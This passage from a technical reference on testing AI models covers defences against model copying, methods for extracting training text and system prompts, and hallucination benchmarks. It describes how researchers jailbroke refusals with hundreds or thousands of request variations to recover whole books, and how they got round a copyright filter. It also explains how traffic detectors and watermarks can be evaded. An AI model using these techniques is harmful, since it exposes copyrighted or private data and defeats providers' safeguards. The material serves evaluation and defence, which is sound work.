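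| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing made the answers worse for users, especially the code, and had no effect on the copy. Only removing the working had a large effect on the copy, and only in maths. It also cut the original's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the model has solved a problem shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the software that removed the working may often have removed or garbled the answer too. If so, the experiment overstates both the protection and the drop in the original's score.

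Small differences in the table mean little. The coding test has 164 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems. This student was also a capable assistant before training, and Jiang doesn't tabulate its scores from that point. A defence could therefore look useless because the student already had the ability it was supposed to copy.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their tests of defences by starting from a Qwen model with no assistant training. One defence, antidistillation sampling, steers the original model towards words that make poor training data for the copy. It lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points against QEDKS and 0.8 points against SeqKD, but raised it by 0.6 points against SODA. The team did not measure whether the altered answers were worse for honest users, so it is unclear from the benchmark whether even the 3.5-point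 reduction would justify any loss in answer quality.

Some newer defences try to avoid harming honest users. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence against attacks that, like QEDKS, build new questions from earlier answers. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence to its reply mentioning an obscure but real topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. The attacker follows it up, gets a true answer that leads to more obscure topics, and uses up its query budget on facts that don't help the copy. Against such an attacker, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 by 6.2% on average across medicine, finance and law, without reducing accuracy for honest users.

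But the experiment used exam questions in place of queries from honest users. A session looks suspicious if it is long and contains lengthy questions with words such as "explain" and "define", so a student revising for an exam could also look suspicious. The student would still get correct answers, but with irrelevant remarks attached.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, as companies report real attackers do. A model normally makes a fresh random choice at each word. Under this defence, two accounts that ask similar questions for the first time get the same random choices, and therefore similar answers. Each account's answers, taken alone, have the same distribution as before, so an honest user with one account gets answers that are just as good.

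In the simplest version, where the model generates without any prompt, 100 accounts with 1,000 requests each get only 1,000 different outputs between them. The bound on the copy's error is then proportional to 1/√1,000 instead of 1/√100,000, so it is ten times larger. With real questions, the effect depends on how varied they are. The defence also has no effect if the interface lets users turn randomness off, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did when they collected their answers.

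### Detecting the queries

A provider can leave its answers alone and look for copying in the traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of queries, because a single query from an attacker usually looks normal. A small model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates

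D = S(honest, honest) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(honest, new),

where S is the average similarity between queries from the two groups. If the new batch resembles past honest traffic, the terms cancel and D is about zero. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, the new ones 0.6 to each other, and the two groups 0.25 to one another, D is 0.4. The provider sets the alarm by comparing honest batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

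The team tested this on queries from four kinds of attack, in batches of 1,500. The detector flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and 0.3% of the honest ones. When attackers sent 10% of the queries, it flagged 93.7% of batches, and at 5% it flagged 59.0%. The detector cannot directly make a copied model worse, and it affects honest users only if the provider acts on a false alarm. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so if the batch mixes many accounts, someone still has to work out which belong to the attacker.

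The same detector did less well in the October 2026 benchmark. Two of the benchmark's authors had helped to develop the detector. It caught all the QEDKS batches, whose templates and follow-up questions stand out, but none of the 20 SeqKD batches, whose questions came mostly from real users. The batches were much smaller, at 50 queries, which gave the detector less data. It raised no false alarms, but the test had only four benign batches, far too few to establish a low false positive rate.

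### Watermarks that should survive in the copy

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. It may help the provider prove that the model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. In a common design, the model slightly favours certain tokens at each step, chosen using a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can count these tokens in a text and calculate how likely such a count would be by chance. A student model trained on enough marked text may pick up the same preferences.

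Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a watermark that multiplied the odds of choosing a token from a selected quarter of the vocabulary by about seven. They trained one copy on 1,000 marked answers and another on the same answers without the mark. The figures below are the detector's p-values, and smaller values are stronger evidence of copying.

| Attack | Copy trained on unmarked answers | Copy trained on marked answers |
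|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

If the provider had tested only the marked QEDKS copy, it would have reported a chance of about one in 40 million of getting such a result by coincidence. But the test gave equally strong evidence against the unmarked copy. In the other two cases, the marked copy gave no convincing evidence. The mark changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The benchmark did not measure whether the mark made the answers worse for honest users.

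Watermarks may work better with more data. Diao and colleagues cite work by Sander and colleagues, who detected a watermark in a student model even when only a small fraction of its training text carried it. The benchmark shows that a provider can't assume it will detect its watermark in a student trained on a thousand answers, and that it needs unmarked copies for comparison before it accuses anyone of copying.

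A provider can also compare a suspect model's answers with its own model's and infer copying if they are similar. In the benchmark, one such method gave three copies lower scores, on the whole, than four models that had not been copied from the original. One of those four, an ordinary assistant from the company that made the original, scored highest.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who suspects a watermark can rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with an automatic paraphraser and by translating the answers into French and back. Both methods weakened the signal from the watermark described above, but that signal was already too faint to count as evidence, so this was a poor test of whether rewriting can remove a strong one. Rewriting also made the copy worse. Paraphrasing reduced its accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, translation reduced it to 48.6%,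 and both cut its similarity to the original by more than half.

*DistillGuard* did not test its altered answers against an adaptive attacker. Jiang points out that an attacker could run code or check arithmetic to filter out deliberately wrong answers. If the provider removes the working from its answers, the attacker can have the student model write its own and keep the attempts that reach the right result. A defence that fails against a naive attacker should also fail against an adaptive one, and the one defence that had an effect might become less effective.

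The traffic detector is easier to evade, because ordinary questions from real users were enough in the benchmark. The trap for follow-up questions depends on recognising a long session, and Dai and Dong acknowledge that an attacker can delay it by splitting the work into several short sessions. None of these experiments found a defence that greatly weakened the copy, left honest users' answers intact and still worked against an attacker who knew about it.

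### What to measure before release

A developer can test conclusively for last-layer recovery, at least by the published attack. The tester collects more lists of scores than the model's width, using every option the interface offers, and checks whether they reveal the width. The developer knows the true weights, so it can also measure the error in any layer the attack recovers. Hiding the log-probabilities is not enough if users can still adjust the scores, because Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack on such interfaces. The test should include older models still on sale and any new option for viewing or adjusting probabilities, since one such option made the 2024 attack possible.

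To test for distillation, the tester can act as the attacker and train student models on the model's answers with several budgets. The most important control is the student's score before training, which both of the benchmarks above lack. The tester should also train another student on an unrelated model's answers to the same questions, to show how much a student would learn from any good answers. The tester then repeats the experiment with the planned defence switched on and runs ordinary quality tests on the defended model. A reasonable pass mark would be a minimum cost for making a copy of a given accuracy and fidelity, because no interface that gives useful answers can rule out copying altogether.

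Traffic detection is harder to validate before release. Its alarm threshold depends on what honest users normally ask, and a new product has no users yet. The developer can set a first threshold using traffic from an earlier model or a limited trial, but must recheck it after release and whenever customers start using the product differently. Linking one attacker's accounts also requires live data, such as payment details and query timing. The developer can test a watermark before release on marked and unmarked student models, but can only use it against a real copy after finding one and getting enough text from it to test.

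## Experiments that recover training text and hidden instructions

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word, and researchers have used this to recover nearly complete novels. Models do not reproduce most of their training text, but a test that recovers none may have failed only because it used the wrong prompts.

### Why a model memorises some passages

Each time a passage appears in pretraining, the weights change slightly. If it appears often enough, the model can learn to predict each word almost with certainty from the words before it. Unusual text shows memorisation most clearly, because a model can finish a common phrase from general knowledge of the language but must have stored the digits of a phone number to reproduce them reliably.

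Memorisation means that a model's weights hold a passage in some form, and extraction means that the model writes it out. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of how repetition in the training data affects extraction. Comma, an open model, received the openings of 1,000 training passages, and ten continuations were sampled for each. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts if the passage occurred once in the training data, and in 48.5% if it occurred ten or more times. The second group contained only 26 passages but accounted for more than half of all successes. The effect was much weaker in another open model, OLMo 3, where the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%.

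Repetition does not fully explain why a model stores some passages and not others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that nobody fully understands the reasons.

### How testers count it

The usual version of the half-passage test described at the start uses 100 tokens, 50 for the opening and 50 for the exact continuation. If the model always picks the likeliest next token, the result is yes or no. Most chatbots pick with some randomness, so Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how often the right continuation would appear, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

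p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

If each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it would appear about once in 200 attempts. The tester can read all 50 probabilities from a single pass over the passage, without sampling. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which is equivalent to about 87% for each token. Text the model has not memorised almost never reaches that threshold.

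Exact matching misses copies with a changed comma or a dropped word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. For one passage, Meta's Llama 2 had a 0% probability of producing an exact copy but an 86% probability of producing a near copy.

A short match between a model's output and training text can be coincidence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) checked news articles written after the largest public training sets were collected. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap with those sets longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe, and 50 tokens (about 37 words) is now the usual minimum length for a match.

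Even a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt supplied the text. In an example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), ChatGPT repeated a *Star Trek* quotation and newly written prose equally well when asked to. This is another reason to include a control group of passages that were not in the training data.

### Planted marker strings

Real private text makes a poor test because copies of it may be scattered through the data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a way around this. The tester inserts a random string, called a canary, into the training data, trains the model, and measures how strongly it prefers that string to similar ones it never saw. The score is called exposure:

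exposure = log₂(n) − log₂(rank),

where n is the number of strings the tester held back, and rank is the canary's position when the tester sorts the strings from most to least likely according to the model.

Suppose a company adds "The locker code is 48317265" to its fine-tuning data and holds back 1,024 other random codes. If the model assigns the planted code a higher probability than any of the others, the code's rank is 1 and its exposure is 10. At rank 16, the exposure is 6. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that if the model has learned nothing about the code, the average rank is 513, which gives an exposure of about 1. The company can then train separate models with the code inserted once, ten times and a hundred times to see how many insertions it takes for exposure to start rising.

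With 1,024 held-back codes, the maximum exposure is 10. Even that score does not show that the model would write out the code if asked, so the tester still has to ask the model for it.

The design of the canary also affects the result. In fine-tuning experiments, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that a canary placed very late in training could score higher than one inserted many more times earlier. Adding more canaries could greatly increase memorisation. The model could also memorise a secret after very few repetitions if it was missing from the example's input or heavily disguised there. Canaries are therefore useful for comparing two training runs that use the same set, but less reliable for estimating how much real data a model has memorised.

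### What a production chatbot revealed in 2023

Nasr and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, without knowing its training data. They found a kind of prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages, some of it copied from the training data. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The output included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, and an email signature with somebody's contact details. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

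To verify the matches, the team combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for runs of 50 tokens from the model's output. This search misses anything outside those sets. Of 494 outputs, the team found 150 on the web by searching Google by hand, while the automatic search had found only 70.

Over 93% of the recovered strings appeared only once, so further queries would probably have produced more new text. Turing's estimate, which the hallucination theorem also uses, gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues consider this bound far too low, because the estimate needs much more data to converge.

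The researchers told OpenAI about the attack 90 days before publishing it. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried. They also found that removing duplicate documents from the training data, a common remedy, only slightly reduced the total amount of text that could be extracted from Pythia, an open model, perhaps because otherwise different documents still shared passages.

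### Whole books from open-weight models

A model can have a low average extraction rate and still have memorised an entire book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, measuring each book separately. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of each window given the first.

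Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. *Memorization* (2025), a study of older books in Llama models, found that the models memorised more of popular books, probably because more copies of them are online.

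### Whole books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text of books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team tried random variations of the request until one worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak.

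The success measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long blocks. The scoring joins blocks separated by a few differing words and discards any block shorter than 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Variations tried | Share of book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost of continuing |
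|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table does not show which model is safest. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case, and most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening.

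When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### A dispute over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may recover more training text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 attempts at each passage. Together, the attempts covered up to 85–90% of a book, and the longest single match was more than 460 words.

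In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on both book studies above, rejects the coverage figure because it counts any match of five consecutive words, far below the usual 37. The summaries also contain names, events and phrases from the original, so a capable model could reassemble short stretches of it without having memorised anything. As a control, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories. It still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest match was only 18 words.

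Liu and colleagues compared the test books with unrelated books and the text generated for them, and found much lower scores. That comparison measures chance overlap but not what a summary reveals. Cooper asks for the whole procedure to be run on books published after the models were trained.

Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports part of the objection. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. The long matches are much better evidence, and Cooper accepts them as real extraction. With GPT-4o, these long matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. So fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long passages of some books, but the 85–90% figure does not reliably measure how much a model has memorised.

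### What a failed extraction shows

A model may have memorised more text than an extraction attempt recovers. Nasr and colleagues showed this with the 1,000 longest strings they had recovered from gpt-3.5-turbo. They gave the same model each string without its last 50 tokens, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A tester who ran only this standard test on the chatbot would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

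No single method finds all the text a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues compared the standard test on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, with an attack that used random snippets of Wikipedia as prompts. Together, the two methods identified 5,628 memorised sequences. The standard test found 5,010 and the attack found 2,417, even though the attack generated several hundred billion tokens.

Refusals can be just as misleading, because a model may refuse to output text it has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text by starting again from the opening of each chapter and retrying after refusals. Google's interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. This kind of filter blocks the output without changing the model's weights, and the team got around it by changing its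 settings and requests.

Post-training can hide text in a similar way. For Llama 3.1 405B, Liu and colleagues found coverage of up to 92% in the pretrained model, 10.5–24.5% after Meta's post-training, and 49.7–80.3% after their own fine-tuning. These figures use the disputed five-word measure, so Nasr and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence.

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the pretrained checkpoint on known training passages with the filters off, then separately attacking the finished product to see whether its safeguards resist the chosen prompts. The checkpoint test matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train the model further.

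### How often it happens in ordinary use

Developers have disputed that their models contain copies of training data. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and a similar statement by Google. Both concern what the weights contain, not how often users see copied text. In court, developers have also cited their safeguards.

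The available measurements suggest that models rarely copy long passages when nobody is trying to extract them. Before their attack, Nasr and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo generate 50 million tokens from random fragments of text, and found that 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning, to write from plot summaries, and its longest match was 26 words. Neither test sampled real customers' requests, and both models are now old. Even at a rate of 0.02%, a service that writes a billion tokens a day would produce 200,000 copied tokens daily. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, however, copied long passages when a user simply asked them to continue a book.

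### Recovering hidden instructions

A developer who knows the true system prompt can score an extraction attempt in several ways. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) counts an attempt as successful only if every sentence of the prompt appears in the attacker's guess, and also reports the share of the prompt's tokens recovered in order. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts a guess whose similarity score is at least 0.9. This catches paraphrases, but it could also accept a guess that gets one important number wrong.

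A planted marker can also show whether a model reveals hidden instructions. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), a study based on an online game, players hid an access code in a prompt and other players tried to extract it. The study checked whether the exact code appeared in the model's output and whether attackers entered the right code immediately after an attack. The second check catches cases where the model reveals the code through hints.

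Without the true prompt to compare against, an outsider can only check whether repeated attempts agree, as *Just Ask* does. This is weaker evidence than entering a recovered code and finding that it works, but most system prompts contain nothing that an outsider can test this way.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. It also advises them to keep passwords and database connection details out of the prompt, because an attacker who finds them can use them in further attacks. Access rules should also be enforced outside the prompt. If only managers may see salaries, the database should check who is asking, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it every time.

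## Benchmarks that measure factual hallucination

A hallucination test needs something to compare the model's output with, just as a tester looking for leaked instructions can use the real system prompt. Depending on its design, the test may use a reference answer, a document supplied with the question, a flaw planted in the question, or a user's complaint about an earlier reply. These designs measure different failures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

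### Short questions without sources

In the simplest design, the model must answer short factual questions from memory, without documents or search tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

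Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as the judge. It compares each reply with the reference answer and classes it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and is a typical hallucination because it looks just like a right answer. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

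If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the benchmark's main scores are:

- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 0.5. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

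### How the most accurate model can have one of the worst rates

In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on this benchmark, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions. The remaining 6% were abstentions and partially correct answers.

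When GPT-5.5 lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. The share of all its answers that were wrong is a different figure. If the last 6% were all abstentions, the model answered 94% of the questions and got 39% of those (37/94) wrong.

The table compares GPT-5.5 with five other models. Each row contains two published figures and the values calculated from them with the formulas. The first four models are from the benchmark's launch in November 2025.

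| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered almost as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 but gave 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, so it led the index. GPT-5.5 would have ranked higher under right-or-wrong grading. The hallucination rate can also be misleading on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate in the table, but it answered so few questions correctly that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

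OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse on this measure, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives rates of 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher. If Sol's accuracy was 55%, for example, wrong answers fell from 41% of all questions to 21%. Astra's rate was still higher than those The Decoder had reported in April for Claude Opus 4.7 (36%) and Grok 4.20 (17%).

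None of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models while building the set and selected for difficulty, so the questions are harder than those most people ask.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Many products give the model a document and ask it to summarise the text or answer from it. To test whether the model's reply is faithful to the document, a judge (usually another model) splits the reply into separate claims and checks whether the document supports each one. The score may be the share of claims that are supported, or the share of replies in which every claim is supported. The judge should also check that the reply does the task, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by copying one sentence from the document.

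In a typical error, the document reports that 9 of 212 patients in a drug trial had side effects, and the summary adds that the side effects were mild. The addition is plausible and may be true, but it is not in the document.

Conversely, if the document is wrong, a model that repeats the mistake passes the test. An attacker who plants a false page in a company's search index would benefit from an assistant that follows its sources closely. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model's statements are true, and a model can score well on AA-Omniscience without sticking to its sources. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" as distinct problems, and also tests whether the model resists false premises.

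### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise test measures whether the model objects when a question makes no sense or assumes something untrue. The invented drugs in the medical example at the start of this reference are one kind of false premise. Other questions assume an impossible connection between real things. BullshitBench, which The Decoder describes, has 100 such questions in software, finance, law, physics and medicine. One asks how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters, and a model that fails typically gives a confident forecast.

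The scoring has three levels: clear pushback, partial pushback, and accepting the nonsense. The Decoder does not say whether a person or a model applies them. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, a company that ranks AI models, put GPT-5.5's pushback rate at about 45%, roughly the same as GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer, had a rate of about 35%. Anthropic's models led the ranking.

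Gostev thinks reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. The result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a 45% score is about ten points either way, so a ten-point gap between two models could be due to chance. Comparing the two models question by question would be more informative.

A release test of this kind also needs a control group of sensible questions on the same subjects. Otherwise, a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Some of the control questions should sound odd but have real answers, because an overcautious model will reject those.

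### Replaying conversations that users flagged

Developers can also build a test from their earlier models' errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test that uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI reports how often its replies contain any factual error and how often they repeat the one the user flagged. If a user had flagged the wrong year for a law, a new reply with the right year but a wrong section number would fail on the first measure and pass on the second.

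OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors, with the biggest improvements at very low reasoning settings. The section does not name a judge. It warns that the conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

That warning covers the absolute rates, but the way the conversations were chosen can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 conversations, users flag the 100 that the old model got wrong. The new model will get about 10 of those 100 wrong, while the old model, which tends to repeat its mistakes, might get 60 wrong. The new model then looks six times better even though the two are equally reliable. OpenAI describes the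 source only as users of its prior models, so it is unclear how many of the flagged replies came from Sol. The test favours Astra more as that number rises. A fairer comparison would use conversations that users flagged in a third model, older than both.

The design also misses any error that users believed, because users flag only the errors they notice, and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject is hard to notice. Its major advantage is that it uses real prompts instead of exam-style questions.

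### Comparing figures from system cards

Hallucination rates from the same developer may count either incorrect claims or responses that contain errors. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reports that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, as graded by a model with web access. If errors were independent and both figures counted the same errors, a response with n claims would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − 0.008)^n, which reaches 5.8% at about seven claims. Under these assumptions, writing longer answers would raise a model's per-response error rate even if its per-claim rate stayed the same.

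OpenAI often announces relative improvements. Signal and Syntax (2026), a news digest, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. The first figure counts claims and the second counts responses, so they cannot be combined into an 85% fall in errors over the year. A relative figure also does not show the starting rate, so a 68% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 16% or from 1% to 0.32%.

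The reasoning setting also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's 51% at maximum effort. A buyer whose product will use the fastest setting should look for results at that setting or rerun the test with it.

Figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the family. Astra's results are not a substitute for results from those models.

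### The hallucination figure that changed

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a launch page for Astra with a table of test results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported for the magazine Fortune that the company had changed several of the figures after the page first appeared. One was Astra's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark". IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fortune story, gives the times of the archived copies:

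- At 2:23 pm Eastern time, the page gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%.
- At 3:11 pm, the figure was still 4.2%.
- At 5:20 pm, after OpenAI had taken the page down and put it back, the figure was 2%, and four other results had also changed.

By 5 September, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, again gave 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figure had roughly halved before returning to 4.2%.

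OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the testing software and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate for the model customers would use. It also said that the benchmark scores were not the reason it took the page down. The explanation about variation is plausible for a score near 60%, where two points hardly matter, but less so for a score of 4.2%, where two points are nearly half the total.

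Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between error rates of 4.2% and 2% is normal variation, because they do not know how many items the test had. With 500 items, the rates would mean 21 errors and 10, a difference that could just about be chance. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, a difference too large to be chance. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained that the system card has hardly any details about this benchmark and omits the number of test items.

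The benchmark's name is also misleading. The launch page lists it under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that counts misleading claims by the model about its own abilities. According to that text, Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which matches their scores of 4.2% and 12.2%. The benchmark therefore probably measures errors such as claiming to have opened a file that the model cannot open. Its scores should not be compared with the 51% from AA-Omniscience, which concerns facts about the world.

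Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data and evaluation, told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. According to The Next Web, he suggested that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI already does something like this in Astra's system card, which has a dated change log. According to the 22 September entry, the company corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, after finding a misconfiguration.

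### Contaminated questions and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers have got into a model's training data. The model may then recall the answer to a test question without knowing the subject any better. Artificial Analysis has released part of AA-Omniscience publicly, so those questions can end up in the training data of later models. A tester can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and private questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the public ones, contamination is the likely reason. Replayed conversations carry a similar risk, so a developer that trains on user complaints has to keep the test conversations out of the training set.

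New questions help, and they are easy to produce for AA-Omniscience because an automated agent writes them from authoritative sources. But the agent can introduce errors into the answer key by misreading its source or writing a question with several right answers. Jackson and colleagues' procedure includes a revision step to address such errors. One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many correct answers. The revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

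A few errors in the answer key can greatly inflate a good model's measured hallucination rate. If a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 10, its true rate is zero. If the key is wrong for three of the 90, the judge marks those three replies as incorrect, and the rate becomes 3/(3 + 10), or 23%. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded hallucinations will be mistakes in the test. To find these mistakes, testers can have a person check the questions on which several strong models agree with one another but disagree with the key.

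### When the judge is a model

Artificial Analysis compared four models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with human grades. The hallucination rate still depends on how the judge separates partially correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, with 6% of its answers graded neither correct nor incorrect. If a stricter judge had marked half of those as incorrect, the rate would have been 40/43, or 93%.

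Short answers are easier to grade than long ones, where the judge model has to find the factual claims, check each one, and decide whether a small error counts. A judge that relies only on what it learned in training can make the same errors as the tested model and mark false claims correct, which is a good reason to give it web access or the source document.

Even a fairly good judge can hide an improvement. Suppose that 10% of an old model's replies contain an error and 2% of a new one's do. The judge catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the clean replies. The rates it reports are

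0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% for the old model, and

0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% for the new one.

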